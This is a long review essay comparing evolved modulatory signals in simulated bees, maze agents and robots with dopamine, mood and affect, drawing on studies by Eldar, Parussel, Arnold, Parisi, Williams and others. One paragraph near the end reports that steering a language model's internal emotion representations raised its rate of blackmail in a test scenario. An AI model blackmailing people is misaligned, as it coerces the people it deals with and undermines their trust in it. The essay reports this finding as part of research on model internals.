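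Neuron P in Niv and colleagues' bees matches the monkey recordings better. If the chosen colour has come to predict 0.7 microlitres, P's output at landing is 0 when the bee receives that amount and −0.7 when the flower is empty. If the colour predicts nothing, receiving 0.7 microlitres gives an output of 0.7. P also responds before the reward, because its output rises when a valuable colour fills more of the view. But the experimenters supplied P and its inputs, and P does not gate learning.

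The maze agent's modulatory neuron responded to a small reward but not to the large one. This resembles the dip in dopamine after a disappointment, but the neuron had no counterpart to the burst after a pleasant surprise. It was also strongly active at every junction, which does not fit a prediction error.

| | Dopamine neurons (1997 pattern) | Bee's gate | Bee's output neuron (inferred) | Maze agent's modulatory neuron |
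|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | rises | high, as at other landings | strongly negative if above the standard | no change for a large reward |
| Fully predicted reward | no change | high | probably weaker | no change for a large reward |
| Omitted reward | falls | high (inferred) | strongly positive | not recorded; negative for a small reward |
| Can go below its resting level | yes | hardly | yes | yes |
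| Direct effect on current action | disputed | none | steers the bee | none |

### Reach, action and sign

Dopamine neurons reach large parts of the brain. Li and colleagues describe their output as a global teaching signal, although this is too simple because dopamine neurons differ from one another. The recorded bee's single modulatory neuron acts on one other neuron and controls the five connections into it. Most of the successful networks were about as small, so they cannot show whether evolution would favour a broadcast signal in a larger brain.

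The evolved modulatory neurons, by design, affect only plasticity. If bursts of dopamine also drive action, as Hennig and colleagues argue, dopamine combines functions that the 2007 bee splits between its output neuron and its modulatory neuron.

The maze experiments show that it can be hard to tell from behavior alone whether a signal affects learning or movement. After the experimenters disabled modulation, most agents could turn only one way. An observer might conclude that the signal controlled movement, although it acts entirely through learning. Dopamine experiments have the same problem whenever an animal has time to learn between the stimulation and the response.

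The bee's gate rests near zero and is never negative, so it cannot reverse a weight change. Dopamine neurons fire at a moderate rate at rest, so they can signal by speeding up or slowing down, although they have less room to slow down. The maze agents' gates can also be positive or negative, but a negative gate does not necessarily mean bad news, because its effect depends on the learning rule.

### The closest match

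Judged by its role, the bee's gate best fits the account of Coddington and colleagues. It scales how much the bee learns from an error, while another neuron determines whether the weights rise or fall. Niv and colleagues similarly describe dopamine as a "now learn" signal for connections in the striatum.

The gate resembles dopamine much less in when it is active. Coddington and colleagues also found that, as training went on, dopamine responded differently to expected and unexpected rewards, and their model reproduces this difference without calculating a reward prediction error. The evolved gate, however, peaked at landing whether or not the bee had reason to expect the reward.

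The backward-looking account fits the gate less well. In Jeong and colleagues' model, the backward association between a cue and a reward changes only when a reward arrives, but the evolved bee also has to learn from empty flowers. Burke and colleagues found that in mice, a reward counts for ten times as much when rewards are ten times further apart. The bee's gate has nothing that would produce this scaling. The wanting account fits worst, because the gate does not directly influence what the bee approaches.

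A signal that sets the learning rate need not correspond to dopamine. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) uses an influential scheme that the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 2002, in which dopamine carries the prediction error and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Lee and colleagues add that acetylcholine may work partly by gating dopamine's effects. On this scheme, the bee's gate would correspond to acetylcholine, and the nearest thing to dopamine would be the error-like part of the output neuron's activity. Lee and colleagues say the scheme may be too simple.

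### Dopamine is not pleasure

If a future experiment evolved a modulatory neuron that passed all three tests, it would still be a mistake to infer that the neuron's activity was like pleasure, even though dopamine is popular shorthand for pleasure. With almost no dopamine in the striatum, the rats that Berridge and Robinson studied stopped pursuing food but still showed normal facial signs of enjoying sugar. Those facial reactions are evidence about liking, though only indirect evidence of what an animal feels.

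The prediction-error account also separates dopamine from pleasure. A reward that an animal fully expects produces no error, yet a familiar meal can be as enjoyable as a surprising one. A cue can produce a large positive error before the animal has tasted anything. If dopamine carries prediction errors, its level at a given moment reflects how events compare with expectations rather than how good they are.

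If dopamine sets the rate of learning, its link with pleasure is even weaker, because animals need to learn from bad outcomes as well as good ones. The evolved bee's gate, for example, opens when the bee lands on a disappointing flower as well as a good one, so an observer who saw only the gate could tell that the bee had landed but not whether the flower was good.

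## Do evolved modulators do what mood does?

A mood outlasts the events that cause it and affects how an animal responds to other things. The modulatory neurons that Soltoggio and colleagues recorded in a bee and in maze agents show no sign of this, as their signals rise and fall with what the agent senses at that moment. Some other evolved agents come closer. In many of the 2002 bees, a surprise at one colour changes what the bee expects from the other, and a few researchers have evolved networks whose modulators fade gradually. But it is doubtful that evolution favoured these features because they work like a mood.

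### Mood as a running average of surprises

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood tracks the average of recent prediction errors. Call this average h. After each event it moves some fraction k of the way towards the latest error:

new h = h + k × (error − h)

Suppose k is 0.1 and h starts at zero. Five errors of +1 in a row raise h to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.41. If every later event turns out exactly as expected, h loses a tenth of its value each time, so it halves after about seven events and is still 0.14 after ten. No single event accounts for its value, which fits the usual idea that a mood has no particular object.

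People's reports of happiness support this part of the theory. Eldar and colleagues describe a gambling task in which participants reported every two or three rounds how happy they were. Their answers depended on whether things had recently gone better than expected, not on total winnings. A smartphone version with 18,420 players gave the same result.

The other part of the theory is that mood changes how good later rewards seem:

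perceived reward = actual reward + f × h

where f sets the strength of the bias. In one experiment, participants learned which slot machines paid well, won or lost $7 in a single draw, and then learned a new set of machines that paid about as well as the first. Finally they chose between old and new machines. Among people who had reported being emotionally unstable, those who won the draw preferred the machines they had met after it, and those who lost preferred the machines they had met before it. The draw had no bearing on the machines, so this is the kind of spillover that researchers look for in a mood. The groups had only 28 people each, and the effect may be weaker in people with steadier moods.

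Eldar and colleagues argue that this bias, though it looks irrational, helps when rewards rise and fall together. Suppose rain has doubled the fruit on every tree in a valley from 1 to 2, and an animal with a learning rate of 0.2 has been pleasantly surprised at five trees. At the sixth, an animal without moods would raise its expectation for that tree from 1 to 1.20. With h at 0.41 and f at 1, the fruit seems worth 2.41 to the moody animal, and its expectation rises to 1.28. It catches up with the change faster and doesn't need to know that rain caused it. Mood can help in the same way when one improvement tends to follow another, as in spring.

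If the sixth tree stands in a dry spot and still yields 1, the animal wrongly raises its expectation to 1.08. A strong bias can also reinforce itself, because a good mood makes outcomes seem better, which produces more good surprises. Eventually expectations overshoot, disappointments follow, and the cycle reverses. Eldar and colleagues suggest that bipolar disorder might involve such swings.

### Other accounts

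Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv extended the theory in 2022, in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour would bring on average in the same situation. If the usual choices would earn 3 on average and the agent picks an option worth 5, the advantage is 2. In this model, mood is a running total of recent advantages that gradually fades. A prediction error is one estimate of an advantage, but information about rejected options also counts, which would explain why people feel worse on learning that an option they turned down paid more. An agent could use the total to learn faster by continuing to change its behaviour in directions that have recently worked.

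Nettle and Bateson (2012) view mood as combining information about recent events and the state of the body to help an animal decide how much effort to put into different activities. They place moods on two scales, sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to threat, so a depressed mood and an anxious one differ in more than how unpleasant they are.

Doya's 2002 scheme describes the settings of a learning system, not mood itself. Besides the roles already described for dopamine and acetylcholine, serotonin sets how much distant rewards count, and norepinephrine sets how strictly an animal sticks to the option that looks best. Parussel (2006), in *A bottom-up approach to emulating emotions using neuromodulation in agents*, points out that engineers have to tune such settings by hand, whereas Doya thinks brains adjust their own. A lasting shift in any of these settings would be as broad as a mood,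 because it would affect everything an animal learns or does. But a high learning rate, unlike a good or bad mood, doesn't indicate whether things are going well or badly.

### Speed and value

The gate in the evolved networks multiplies the change in a weight, while mood in Eldar and colleagues' model adds a term to the reward. If an agent expects 0.4 from a flower that always holds 0.8, and closes half the remaining gap at each visit, its expectation rises to 0.6, then 0.7, and on towards 0.8. Halving the gate slows the rise, to 0.5 and then 0.575, but the expectation still approaches 0.8. This is because the gate multiplies every term in the learning rule, so with a constant reward the weight settles at the same value for any positive gate level. If a bad mood makes each reward seem 0.2 smaller, however, the expectation settles at 0.6.

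Research on depression suggests that low mood is more like the second case. Eldar and colleagues cite evidence that rewards affect people's later choices less when they are in a depressed mood, and that valuing rewards less explains this better than learning more slowly does.

A gate could still bias what an agent expects if it opened wider for good surprises than for bad ones. Suppose a flower holds a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An agent with a learning rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones will come to expect about 0.67 instead of 0.5. The recorded bee's gate opens almost equally for good and bad flowers, so it doesn't create this bias. The maze agent's modulatory neuron distinguishes large from small rewards, but the recordings don't show its response carrying over to later trips.

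### Making a signal last

Biological modulation lasts because many modulators act on receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the neuron, as Lo (2012) explains in *Neuromodulation in Artificial Systems*. If the reactions lead the neuron to make new ion channels, the change in its behaviour lasts especially long.

The basic artificial model has no such chemistry. The program recalculates the modulatory total at every step from the signals arriving then, so the gate returns to its resting level almost as soon as those signals stop. The changes it has made to the weights remain.

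A loop could keep the signal going, but in the maze networks a modulatory neuron cannot form one by connecting to itself, because its output affects only how its target learns, not the target's activity. A standard neuron would have to hold the state and drive the modulatory neuron.

Such a neuron could compute a close approximation of h. A standard neuron with the maze networks' activity function and a self-connection of 1.8 keeps about nine tenths of a small activity from one step to the next. If it also receives a prediction error through a weight of 0.2, five errors of +1 raise its activity to about 0.37, close to the running average of 0.41.

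But rewards do not arrive at every step. Niv and colleagues' bees took about ten steps per trial, and over ten steps this neuron would lose about two thirds of its activity. To keep at least three quarters, it would need a self-connection between roughly 1.95 and 2. Above 2, it would get stuck at one value. Given how the maze genome encodes weights, the gene for that connection would have to lie between about 0.580 and 0.585, on a scale from −1 to 1. Evolution could find a value in that range, but the range is narrow. Most of the successful 2007 bees also had only one standard neuron, which was already used for steering.

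The weights can hold a lasting state instead. The 2007 bee's standard for a good flower, calculated earlier from its starting weights, resembles a mood in that it depends on recent rewards and applies to both colours. But it shifts the bee's judgement the opposite way. In Eldar and colleagues' model, a run of pleasant surprises makes the next reward seem better. The bee has something closer to rising expectations, since a flower holding 0.7 microlitres counts as good at the start but as a disappointment after a single flower holding 0.8.

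### Gases and slowly changing levels

Other researchers made the modulator itself persist. Husbands, Smith and colleagues introduced GasNets in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (1998), taking the idea from nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses between neurons and alters how they work. Neurons in a GasNet affect one another both through ordinary connections and by releasing a simulated gas, which spreads to nearby neurons and changes how strongly they respond. The gas builds up and clears gradually, so its effects depend on the network's recent activity.

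In *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, Smith, Husbands and colleagues report that GasNets evolved significantly faster than the same networks with the gas turned off on several robot tasks. They analysed robots that had to tell shapes apart by sight and concluded that the gas helped because it let the networks adapt their timing. GasNets were also easier to re-evolve when the environment changed.

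GasNets show that evolution can use slow modulation, but the gas in these robots mainly changes the activity of neurons, whereas the bees' gate controls their learning. *The Shifting Network*, by Husbands, Philippides and colleagues, describes simulated gases that alter the properties of connections as well as neurons, so the distinction is not absolute. Even so, a gas that improves a robot's timing does not record how well things have been going.

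In *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, Krichmar (2013) designed by hand something closer to a mood. A small wheeled robot has slowly changing levels of "dopamine" and "serotonin". A salient event multiplies a level by 1.25, so three in a row raise it from 1 to about 1.95. The level then drifts back towards 1 at a rate that represents how quickly the brain removes the chemical. High serotonin is meant to make the robot withdrawn, so that it follows walls or looks for its docking station. High dopamine is meant to make it curious, so that it crosses open space and investigates objects.

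The robot's serotonin and dopamine levels build up over several events, fade slowly and influence everything it does. But Krichmar decided that a bright light would raise serotonin and an interesting object would raise dopamine, and chose how fast the levels fade. The robot shows that a few simple equations can produce a mood-like state, but not whether selection would produce one.

### Surprise that spreads to other flowers

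The 2002 bees have no modulatory neurons, but the coefficient C in their learning rule can produce a kind of spillover. If C is positive, a good surprise at a blue flower also raises the reward the bee expects from yellow flowers, and a bad surprise lowers it. For example, if the learning rate is 0.8, C is 0.3 and the constant term D is zero, finding 0.5 microlitres more than expected in a blue flower raises the yellow weight by 0.12. The new expectation lasts until another landing changes it.

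This is one of the things Eldar and colleagues think mood is for, since news about one source of food changes what the animal expects from another. The mechanism is different, because the bee stores the effect separately for each colour and has no general state that makes the next reward seem better. Even so, if evolution had consistently favoured a positive C, that would be evidence that selection for foraging can produce mood-like spillover. It did not:

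| Successful run | Average A | Average C | C − A | Bees with positive C, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 24 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 3 | −1.7 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 100 |

The bees within a run are close relatives that inherited their C from shared ancestors, so the five runs give only five independent results. The three runs in which all 100 bees agree are therefore not strong evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least three times in five tosses half the time.

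Selection seems to have acted instead on C − A, which scales learning about the chosen colour and was well above zero in every run. C − A can be well above zero when C is positive, or when C is negative and A is more strongly negative. A positive C may therefore have spread because it helped the bee learn about the flower it was on, with the spillover as a side effect.

Spillover was also of little use in the bees' environment, because when the colours swapped roles, one became worse and the other better. Suppose a bee expects 0.7 from blue and finds a blue flower empty after the swap. A C of 0.3 lowers its expectation of yellow by about 0.17, even though yellow is now the better colour. A C of −0.3 would raise it by the same amount. By Eldar and colleagues' reasoning, selection should favour a positive C where both colours improve and worsen together, but Niv and colleagues' bees never experienced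 those conditions.

### Agents with fading modulators

Parussel wanted to learn about emotion by giving agents neuromodulators and testing how the neuromodulators were useful. In the main experiments, each agent has a body with a store of energy and a store of water, but no surroundings. At each turn, the agent picks one of ten actions, which add or remove up to two points of energy or water, or do nothing. If its network fails to choose, the agent loses two points of both, a larger loss than any action causes.

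The network has three layers of neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes. Its input signals are strong after a harmful action and weak after a helpful one. When the input neurons fire, they release one of two modulators, for hunger or thirst. Neurons in the middle layer have randomly assigned receptors, through which a modulator raises or lowers their sensitivity to input or their likelihood of passing on a spike. Between releases, the modulator drains away at a set rate, a process called re-uptake.

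Each modulator therefore works as a fading record of recent setbacks in one bodily need. This is closer to Eldar and colleagues' average than anything in the bees or maze agents, though it tracks changes in the body rather than prediction errors. However, Parussel designed the layout by hand, including the link between modulators and setbacks, and used evolution only to tune its numbers, including the re-uptake rates.

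Evolution produced faster re-uptake than Parussel had expected, and modulator levels changed rapidly and continuously. Parussel had thought the modulators would provide a lasting context, for instance by keeping a hungry agent looking for food. Slow modulators may have had little use in a world where every action immediately changes the body. A separate attempt to make agents switch between needs on command gave no interesting results, which Parussel attributes partly to a poor fitness function.

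### What the modulators did

Parussel compared agents with modulators to otherwise similar agents without them. Because each genome leaves part of the wiring to chance, Parussel averaged the results of 450 agents built from the same genome in most tests. Over lives of 1,000 turns, both kinds learned to alternate between the best energy action and the best water action, but the agents without modulators did slightly better.

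When the agents lived for 10,000 turns instead of 1,000, activity in the networks without modulators died out. Their weights stopped changing and the agents kept repeating one action. The modulated agents stayed active and went on alternating. Parussel concludes that the unmodulated agents had evolved to suit a life of exactly 1,000 turns. When Parussel evolved new agents with lives of varying length, the networks stayed active without modulation, and the unmodulated agents again did slightly better.

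Modulators helped more when the input signals were unreliable. Parussel added increasing amounts of random noise and recorded how much energy and water the agents had gained by the end of their lives:

| Agents | Highest average gain | Lowest average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifespan, no modulators | 1658 | 262 |
| Fixed lifespan, modulators | 1538 | 533 |
| Varying lifespan, no modulators | 1552 | 227 |
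| Varying lifespan, modulators | 1535 | 334 |

The agents did worse with modulators when there was little noise, but the modulators made them more robust when there was a lot. Parussel remarks that an agent might look emotional to an observer if it raised its modulator levels in noisy conditions, because it would ignore fine detail in what it sensed. However, each row is for a single evolved genome, so some of the difference could come from the particular genomes compared.

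The ablation tests began with a failed attempt, following Doya, to let a modulator control the learning rate. Parussel found that the agents still adapted when that rate was zero and, though less well, even with every known learning mechanism switched off. The cause was the random starting weights, which made some neurons fire sooner than others. When an output fired early and improved the body's state, the input signals weakened, which kept slower outputs from firing. Adaptation stopped only when Parussel set all the weights to the same value.

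Parussel then restored the mechanisms one at a time. Most of the agents could learn again with either weight changes or a mechanism that adjusts each neuron according to how often it has fired. Modulation alone made the network more active, so the agent was more likely to choose some action, but the agent did not learn which actions were good. With all the mechanisms off, agents that had evolved with modulation failed to choose about half the time and did worse than an agent acting at random.

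The modulators in these agents therefore regulate a system that learns by other means. They stop it from becoming inactive or responding too strongly. Moods may do something similar, but the modulators' signals fade quickly and don't change how good or bad later outcomes seem.

### A theory of emotion, and no emotions

Parussel ends with a tentative theory. An animal's brain contains many specialised circuits, and some combinations work better than others in a given situation. Evolution could wire the brain so that certain sights or bodily states trigger the release of a modulator that activates a useful combination. Observers would then call such a combination an "emotion" when its effect on behaviour is large and distinctive. This could explain why emotions are so hard to define from the outside.

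The thesis illustrates this with a grazing animal that senses a possible predator. Rising modulator levels push its brain out of a settled state, making it more alert and able to switch to other actions. If the predator leaps, other modulators narrow the options to fleeing and keep the animal running after the predator is out of sight. Parussel notes that this fits Fellous's view of emotions as patterns of modulation. The example matches brief emotions such as fear better than moods, since the modulators respond to a particular threat rather than to how the animal's life has been going.

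The experiments support only parts of this theory. Modulators kept a network active and made it less sensitive to its input, but no agent met a predator or switched between whole patterns of behaviour. Parussel also put some agents in a simple world with food and obstacles. The agents did better than chance, but Parussel suspected that they were responding only to their own bodies. Parussel leaves it to animal research to establish whether natural emotions work as proposed.

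Parussel declined to call any part of the agents an emotion, and used "hunger" and "thirst" only as convenient names for signals. Parussel argued that no anatomist has ever found an emotion by dissecting a brain, so there is no reason to expect one as a component of an artificial brain. Building a system to fit a working definition of emotion shows that the definition can be implemented, but not that it is correct.

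## Is regulating learning enough to make a signal affective?

Parussel would not call any part of an evolved agent an emotion. Other researchers have used the word more freely, even for mechanisms that only adjust how fast a network learns. Evolutionary experiments help in judging such labels because they offer a likely example of an agent that regulates its learning without registering anything as good or bad, and a likely example of one that has emotion-like control over its behaviour without regulating its learning.

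### Learning without seeing the reward

In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) asked how evolution could produce animals that learn from information other than reward. Rats, for example, can learn their way around a maze before they find any food there.

In the simulated task, an agent starts each trial at the centre of a flat plane, with a target one unit away in a random direction. It takes ten steps of up to 0.1 units each, so it can reach the target only by going straight there. Its reward at the end is 1 minus its remaining distance from the target. An agent that reaches the target earns 1, one that stays put earns 0, and one that walks straight in a random direction earns about −0.27 on average.

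The agent sees the target's position in a rotated coordinate system. The angle of rotation stays the same for a life of 50 trials but differs between lives. If the angle is 90 degrees, a target to the east appears to the north, and an agent that walks north ends up further from the target than it started. No inherited rule for turning what the agent sees into movement works at every angle, so each agent has to learn its own.

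One step is enough to reveal the angle. Suppose the agent moves 0.1 units east. With no rotation, the target would seem to shift 0.1 units west. If it seems to shift south instead, the rotation is 90 degrees. This works equally well whether the step is towards the target or away from it. The reward is much less informative, because it is one number at the end of the trial. A reward of 0.3 shows that the agent finished 0.7 units from the target, but not in which direction it went wrong.

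The agents can learn through A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and through modulatory projections that evolution can add or remove. In A2C, part of the network chooses movements and another part, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. The modulatory projections receive signals from the network's hidden neurons and its inputs, which are the target's current and previous apparent positions and the agent's last movement. They don't receive the reward or the critic's estimate.

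The projections are more powerful than the gates in the bee and maze networks, because they also specify what value each weight should move towards:

change in weight = g × b × (target weight − current weight)

Here g is a rate for a group of connections and b is a rate for one connection, both between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.2 with a target of 0.8 rises by 0.3 when g is 1 and b is 0.5. If either rate is 0, the weight stays the same. The projections therefore determine both what the agent learns and when.

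### How modulation replaced reward

Each evolutionary run had 100 agents per generation and lasted 1,500 generations. The program gave every agent 64 separate lives, each with a different angle. At the start, the reinforcement-learning rate was zero, so the agents did not learn at all. Arnold and colleagues describe four phases in the run they analysed most closely:

- In generation 3, a mutation switched on reinforcement learning.
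- In generation 5, modulation began to help, but could not yet produce useful learning alone.
- From about generation 10, agents learned more and more through modulation, and reinforcement learning changed their weights less.
- From about generation 100, performance levelled off near its maximum. By the end of the run, reinforcement learning no longer changed the weights.

The other four runs followed the same course with somewhat different timing. The table compares the final agent with three alternatives:

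| Learner | Performance |
|---|---|
| A2C without evolution | over 3,000 trials to converge |
| Evolved with A2C only | about 0.7 after 50 trials |
| Evolved with A2C and modulation driven only by the critic | about 0.75 after 50 trials |
| Evolved with A2C and modulation driven by inputs and hidden neurons | over 0.9 after 5 trials |

The final agent averages 0.3 on its first trial because it learns while moving. It sets off in much the same direction whatever the angle, then curves towards the target. Its first steps show how its movements change what it sees.

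Producing an agent this fast took an evolutionary run of 480 million trials. A2C had no such preparation and can learn many other tasks. The evolved agents in the second and third rows make a fairer comparison, and their results suggest that access to richer information accounted for much of the difference.

In a run that allowed only modulation, without reinforcement learning, performance stayed around zero for all 1,500 generations, although the main experiment shows that good solutions existed. Arnold and colleagues think that reward-driven learning first discovers what is worth learning, and that evolution can then find quicker ways to learn it.

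Their program made the second step easier. Half of the mutations to the modulatory weights were guided rather than random. They adjusted a projection to reproduce what the parent had learned, but sooner, and gave more weight to lives in which the parent had earned more. These mutations could do little without successful learning to copy. The researchers acknowledge that they are biologically implausible, so the experiment is better evidence that modulation can take over from reward than that it does so in nature.

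Modulation controlled all of the final agent's learning without a reward signal. This is strong evidence that a signal can regulate learning without indicating how well the agent is doing.

This is not quite proof, because the agent can see how far away the target is. Rotating the view does not change that distance, and the reward is 1 minus the distance, so the modulatory projections could in principle have evolved to respond to progress. Comparing the weight changes after steps towards and away from the target would help settle this, since both kinds of step carry the same information about the angle.

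### A circuit that changes behaviour

Parisi (2011), in *The other half of the embodied mind*, describes the opposite case, using an experiment that Parisi and Petrosino reported in 2010. Simulated Khepera robots look for food in an area where a predator sometimes appears, and they die if it touches them. A genetic algorithm sets the weights of their networks.

One population also has an "emotional circuit", a few extra units that receive signals from the predator sensors and send them to the internal or motor units. Each unit has an activation threshold and can stay active after the input has gone. Evolution sets the threshold and how the activity persists. For example, a unit that kept 80% of its activity at each time step would still have about a third of it after five steps.

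The robots with the circuit lived longer. They stopped foraging and fled as soon as the predator appeared, while the others switched more slowly. In further experiments, robots had to choose between eating and drinking, eating and mating, eating and caring for offspring, or eating and resting after an injury. The circuit improved performance in all of these experiments.

This circuit changes the activity of other units, and so what the robot does, without changing how their connections learn. It has several features of fear, since it responds to danger, stays active after the robot first sees the danger, and gives escape priority over food.

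The comparison does not show which feature of the circuit matters. The robots see only what is in front of them, so a robot that turns to flee may lose sight of the predator. A unit that stays active would keep the robot fleeing, but any short-term memory might work just as well. The experimenters also connected the circuit to the predator sensors by hand, so evolution tuned an alarm that was already there.

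A later experiment from the same research group suggests how much the name depends on the researchers' interests. *Selective attention enables action selection* (Petrosino, Parisi and Nolfi, 2013) describes foraging robots evolved with and without internal modulatory connections. Both kinds could choose between conflicting actions, but those with the connections did so more effectively, and the researchers called this selective attention rather than emotion.

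Robots can also behave fearfully without a dedicated emotional circuit. In *Basic emotions and adaptation* (Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues, 2017), simulated robots keep or discard objects. A wrong choice brings an electric shock, which shortens the robot's life. Because the objects all look the same, the robot has to work out from its own results whether its environment is safe or dangerous.

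The robots evolved to gather this information and then switch to an inherited pattern of behaviour that suited the environment. Networks without recurrent connections could also do this, although the best performance required a unit that tracked time. But the experimenters had supplied inputs that recorded the outcomes of past actions. Fearful behaviour is therefore poor evidence of the kind of mechanism behind it.

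### What different theories require

Arbib and Fellous describe motivation in a robot as a process that evaluates the current state and adjusts the priorities of different functions, for example by making fleeing more urgent and feeding less so. They compare emotion to the way these biases interact with more careful calculation, an interaction that can go wrong when a quick commitment overrides better judgement. Parisi's circuit sets priorities in this way, at least for a single danger, but the bee's gate does not, because it doesn't affect what the bee is currently doing.

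Their review also covers a scheme by Ortony and colleagues in which affect comes in degrees. In it, fixed reactions involve only the most rudimentary affect, well-learned routines involve primitive and unconscious emotions, and full emotions require self-reflection. On this scheme, a small evolved network could have some affect without having emotions in the ordinary sense.

Parisi agrees that emotions help an animal choose between competing motivations, but adds that they depend on the body. In animals, the brain sends signals to the heart, the gut and the hormonal system, whose responses influence the brain. Parisi therefore calls for an "internal robotics", in which a robot's artificial brain interacts with artificial organs.

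Parisi's own robots hardly meet this standard. The predator robot's circuit receives signals only from outside. Other robots sense their energy, water or injuries, but their circuits send no signals back to any organ. Parisi still says that these robots have emotions and can even "feel" them, in the sense that the circuit has a clear function in their behaviour. This functional standard is much easier to meet than the bodily one, and it does not address whether the robot has conscious experience.

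Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe emotions by two core functions, without requiring a biological body or feeling. The first is appraisal, which means interpreting a situation in light of what matters to the individual. The second is reorganising how the individual responds. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions, makes threatening things easier to remember and prepares the body for action. These changes last longer than a reflex and usually end when the situation is over.

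Goldenberg and Gross argue that even a group can have an emotion in this sense, if a shared threat focuses its attention and speeds up its decisions. They are more doubtful about a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic researchers found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts. Strengthening the representation of desperation and suppressing that of calm raised the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the representations influence what the model writes, but see no sign that they reorganise its attention, speed or motivation.

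The bee's gate falls well short of this standard because it affects only one process, the learning of a single neuron's connections. Parisi's circuit does more, since it speeds up a decision and changes the robot's priorities, but its appraisal is crude. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how each interprets it, whereas the circuit simply links the sight of a predator to fleeing.

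Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, sets out criteria for a state to function as valence, whether or not anyone consciously feels it. The state should be internal and temporary, distinguish good from bad, come in degrees and arise without anyone asking about it. A positive state should motivate the agent to continue or repeat something, and a negative one should motivate it to stop or avoid something.

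Williams adds several features that are harder to find. Valence can motivate an agent to change the state itself, as when a person takes a painkiller that doesn't treat the injury. It may provide a common scale for comparing unlike things, such as food and rest. Lasting moods and emotions bias attention, memory and judgement. The state also has to belong to the agent, since an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain.

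Williams applies these criteria to language models and concludes that the evidence does not yet establish valence in them, even in the functional sense. The ownership requirement is a particular problem for models that represent the emotions of many characters. It is less of a problem for the simulated bees, which have no representations of other bees' states to confuse with their own. But the 2007 bee's gate fails a more basic test, because it opens almost equally for good and bad flowers.

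It is unclear how many of the harder features a simple agent needs. As Williams points out, some parts of the human pattern may be essential to valence and others peculiar to humans. A definition that required every human feature would exclude other animals too easily, while one that required only a signed internal state would include too much.

Many philosophers also regard conscious experience as essential to valence, and none of the evolutionary experiments can show whether an agent has it. Williams describes a view on which functional valence is necessary but not sufficient for sentience. On that view, even a signal that met every functional test would not settle whether the agent is sentient.

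### The learning-rate objection

A program can start with a learning rate of 0.1 and halve it every 1,000 steps. This schedule takes only one line of code, but it affects every connection in the network and changes how much the network learns from each later event. If a broad and lasting influence on learning were enough to make something affective, this schedule would be affective too.

Some engineers come close to saying that regulating learning is enough to make a signal affective. *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification* (2026) cites earlier work on face recognition that adjusted a network's learning rate according to positive and negative "emotional states", and another method called emotional backpropagation. In their 2026 paper on neurotransmitters, Li and colleagues describe the same kind of mechanism, modulator networks that output learning-rate multipliers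 and plasticity gates, but treat these networks simply as engineering components.

The best reply is that an affective signal must evaluate how things are going for the agent, and the schedule does not, because it depends only on how much time has passed. Imagine two copies of an agent, one in a rich field and the other in a field with no nectar. After 1,000 steps the first has done much better than the second, but the schedule has halved the learning rate in both.

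A learning schedule that responds to results is harder to dismiss as a candidate for affect. *NeuMoSync* (2026) describes a trained modulator for networks that learn a series of image-classification tasks. One of its signals rises at the start of each task and then settles, which the paper compares to norepinephrine's response to novelty. The paper also reports that plasticity and the effective learning rate fall, possibly in response to unexpected bad outcomes such as a sudden drop in accuracy.

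If that interpretation is right, this modulator tracks how things are going, at least relative to the task. But a measure of progress is not the same as valence. Williams gives the example of a cool-headed chess player who follows the state of the game without much pleasure or displeasure. People can also feel more anxious as they get closer to a goal. An image classifier, unlike the chess player, cannot seek or avoid anything, so its modulator cannot motivate it the way valence motivates an animal.

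The evaluation also needs a direction, positive or negative. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) proposes an "affective" signal that shows human teachers when a robot is learning, even if it still seems to be failing. The signal is the average size of the robot's last few prediction errors, regardless of sign. Five errors of +1 therefore produce the same signal as five errors of −1. The running average that Eldar and colleagues use to model mood would rise after the positive errors and fall after the negative ones.

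Hilpert and colleagues left out the sign on purpose, because the teacher needs to know how much the robot is learning. Their signal may well be useful for that. But they describe affect as a currency for evaluating events relative to current goals, and by that description the signal is incomplete, because it indicates that something important happened but not whether it was good or bad. The bee's gate has the same limitation.

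Research on people also suggests distinguishing evaluation from learning. Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, asked people about their feelings during learning tasks. The results are initial evidence that the valence of a response reflects a stimulus's value relative to a reference point, rather than how strongly the stimulus reinforces behaviour. Valence still influenced learning, since people came to prefer options that made them feel better as well as options that paid more. On this account, affect is an evaluation that can guide learning but is distinct from the learning mechanism.

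### What counts as good for the agent?

The reply to the learning-rate objection depends on what it means for things to go well "for the agent". One answer refers to the agent's goals. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that machine emotions correspond to built-in costs together with a trainable critic that anticipates outcomes. This view would attribute emotions to a great many reinforcement-learning agents, which may be too generous.

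LeCun's idea has an odd consequence for the agents that learned to find the target. They began with a critic, but by the end of the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed, its output no longer had any function. If the critic was the emotion-like part, evolution had stopped using it while making the agent a better learner. (Selection still favoured agents that got close to the target, but whether that history matters is a separate question.)

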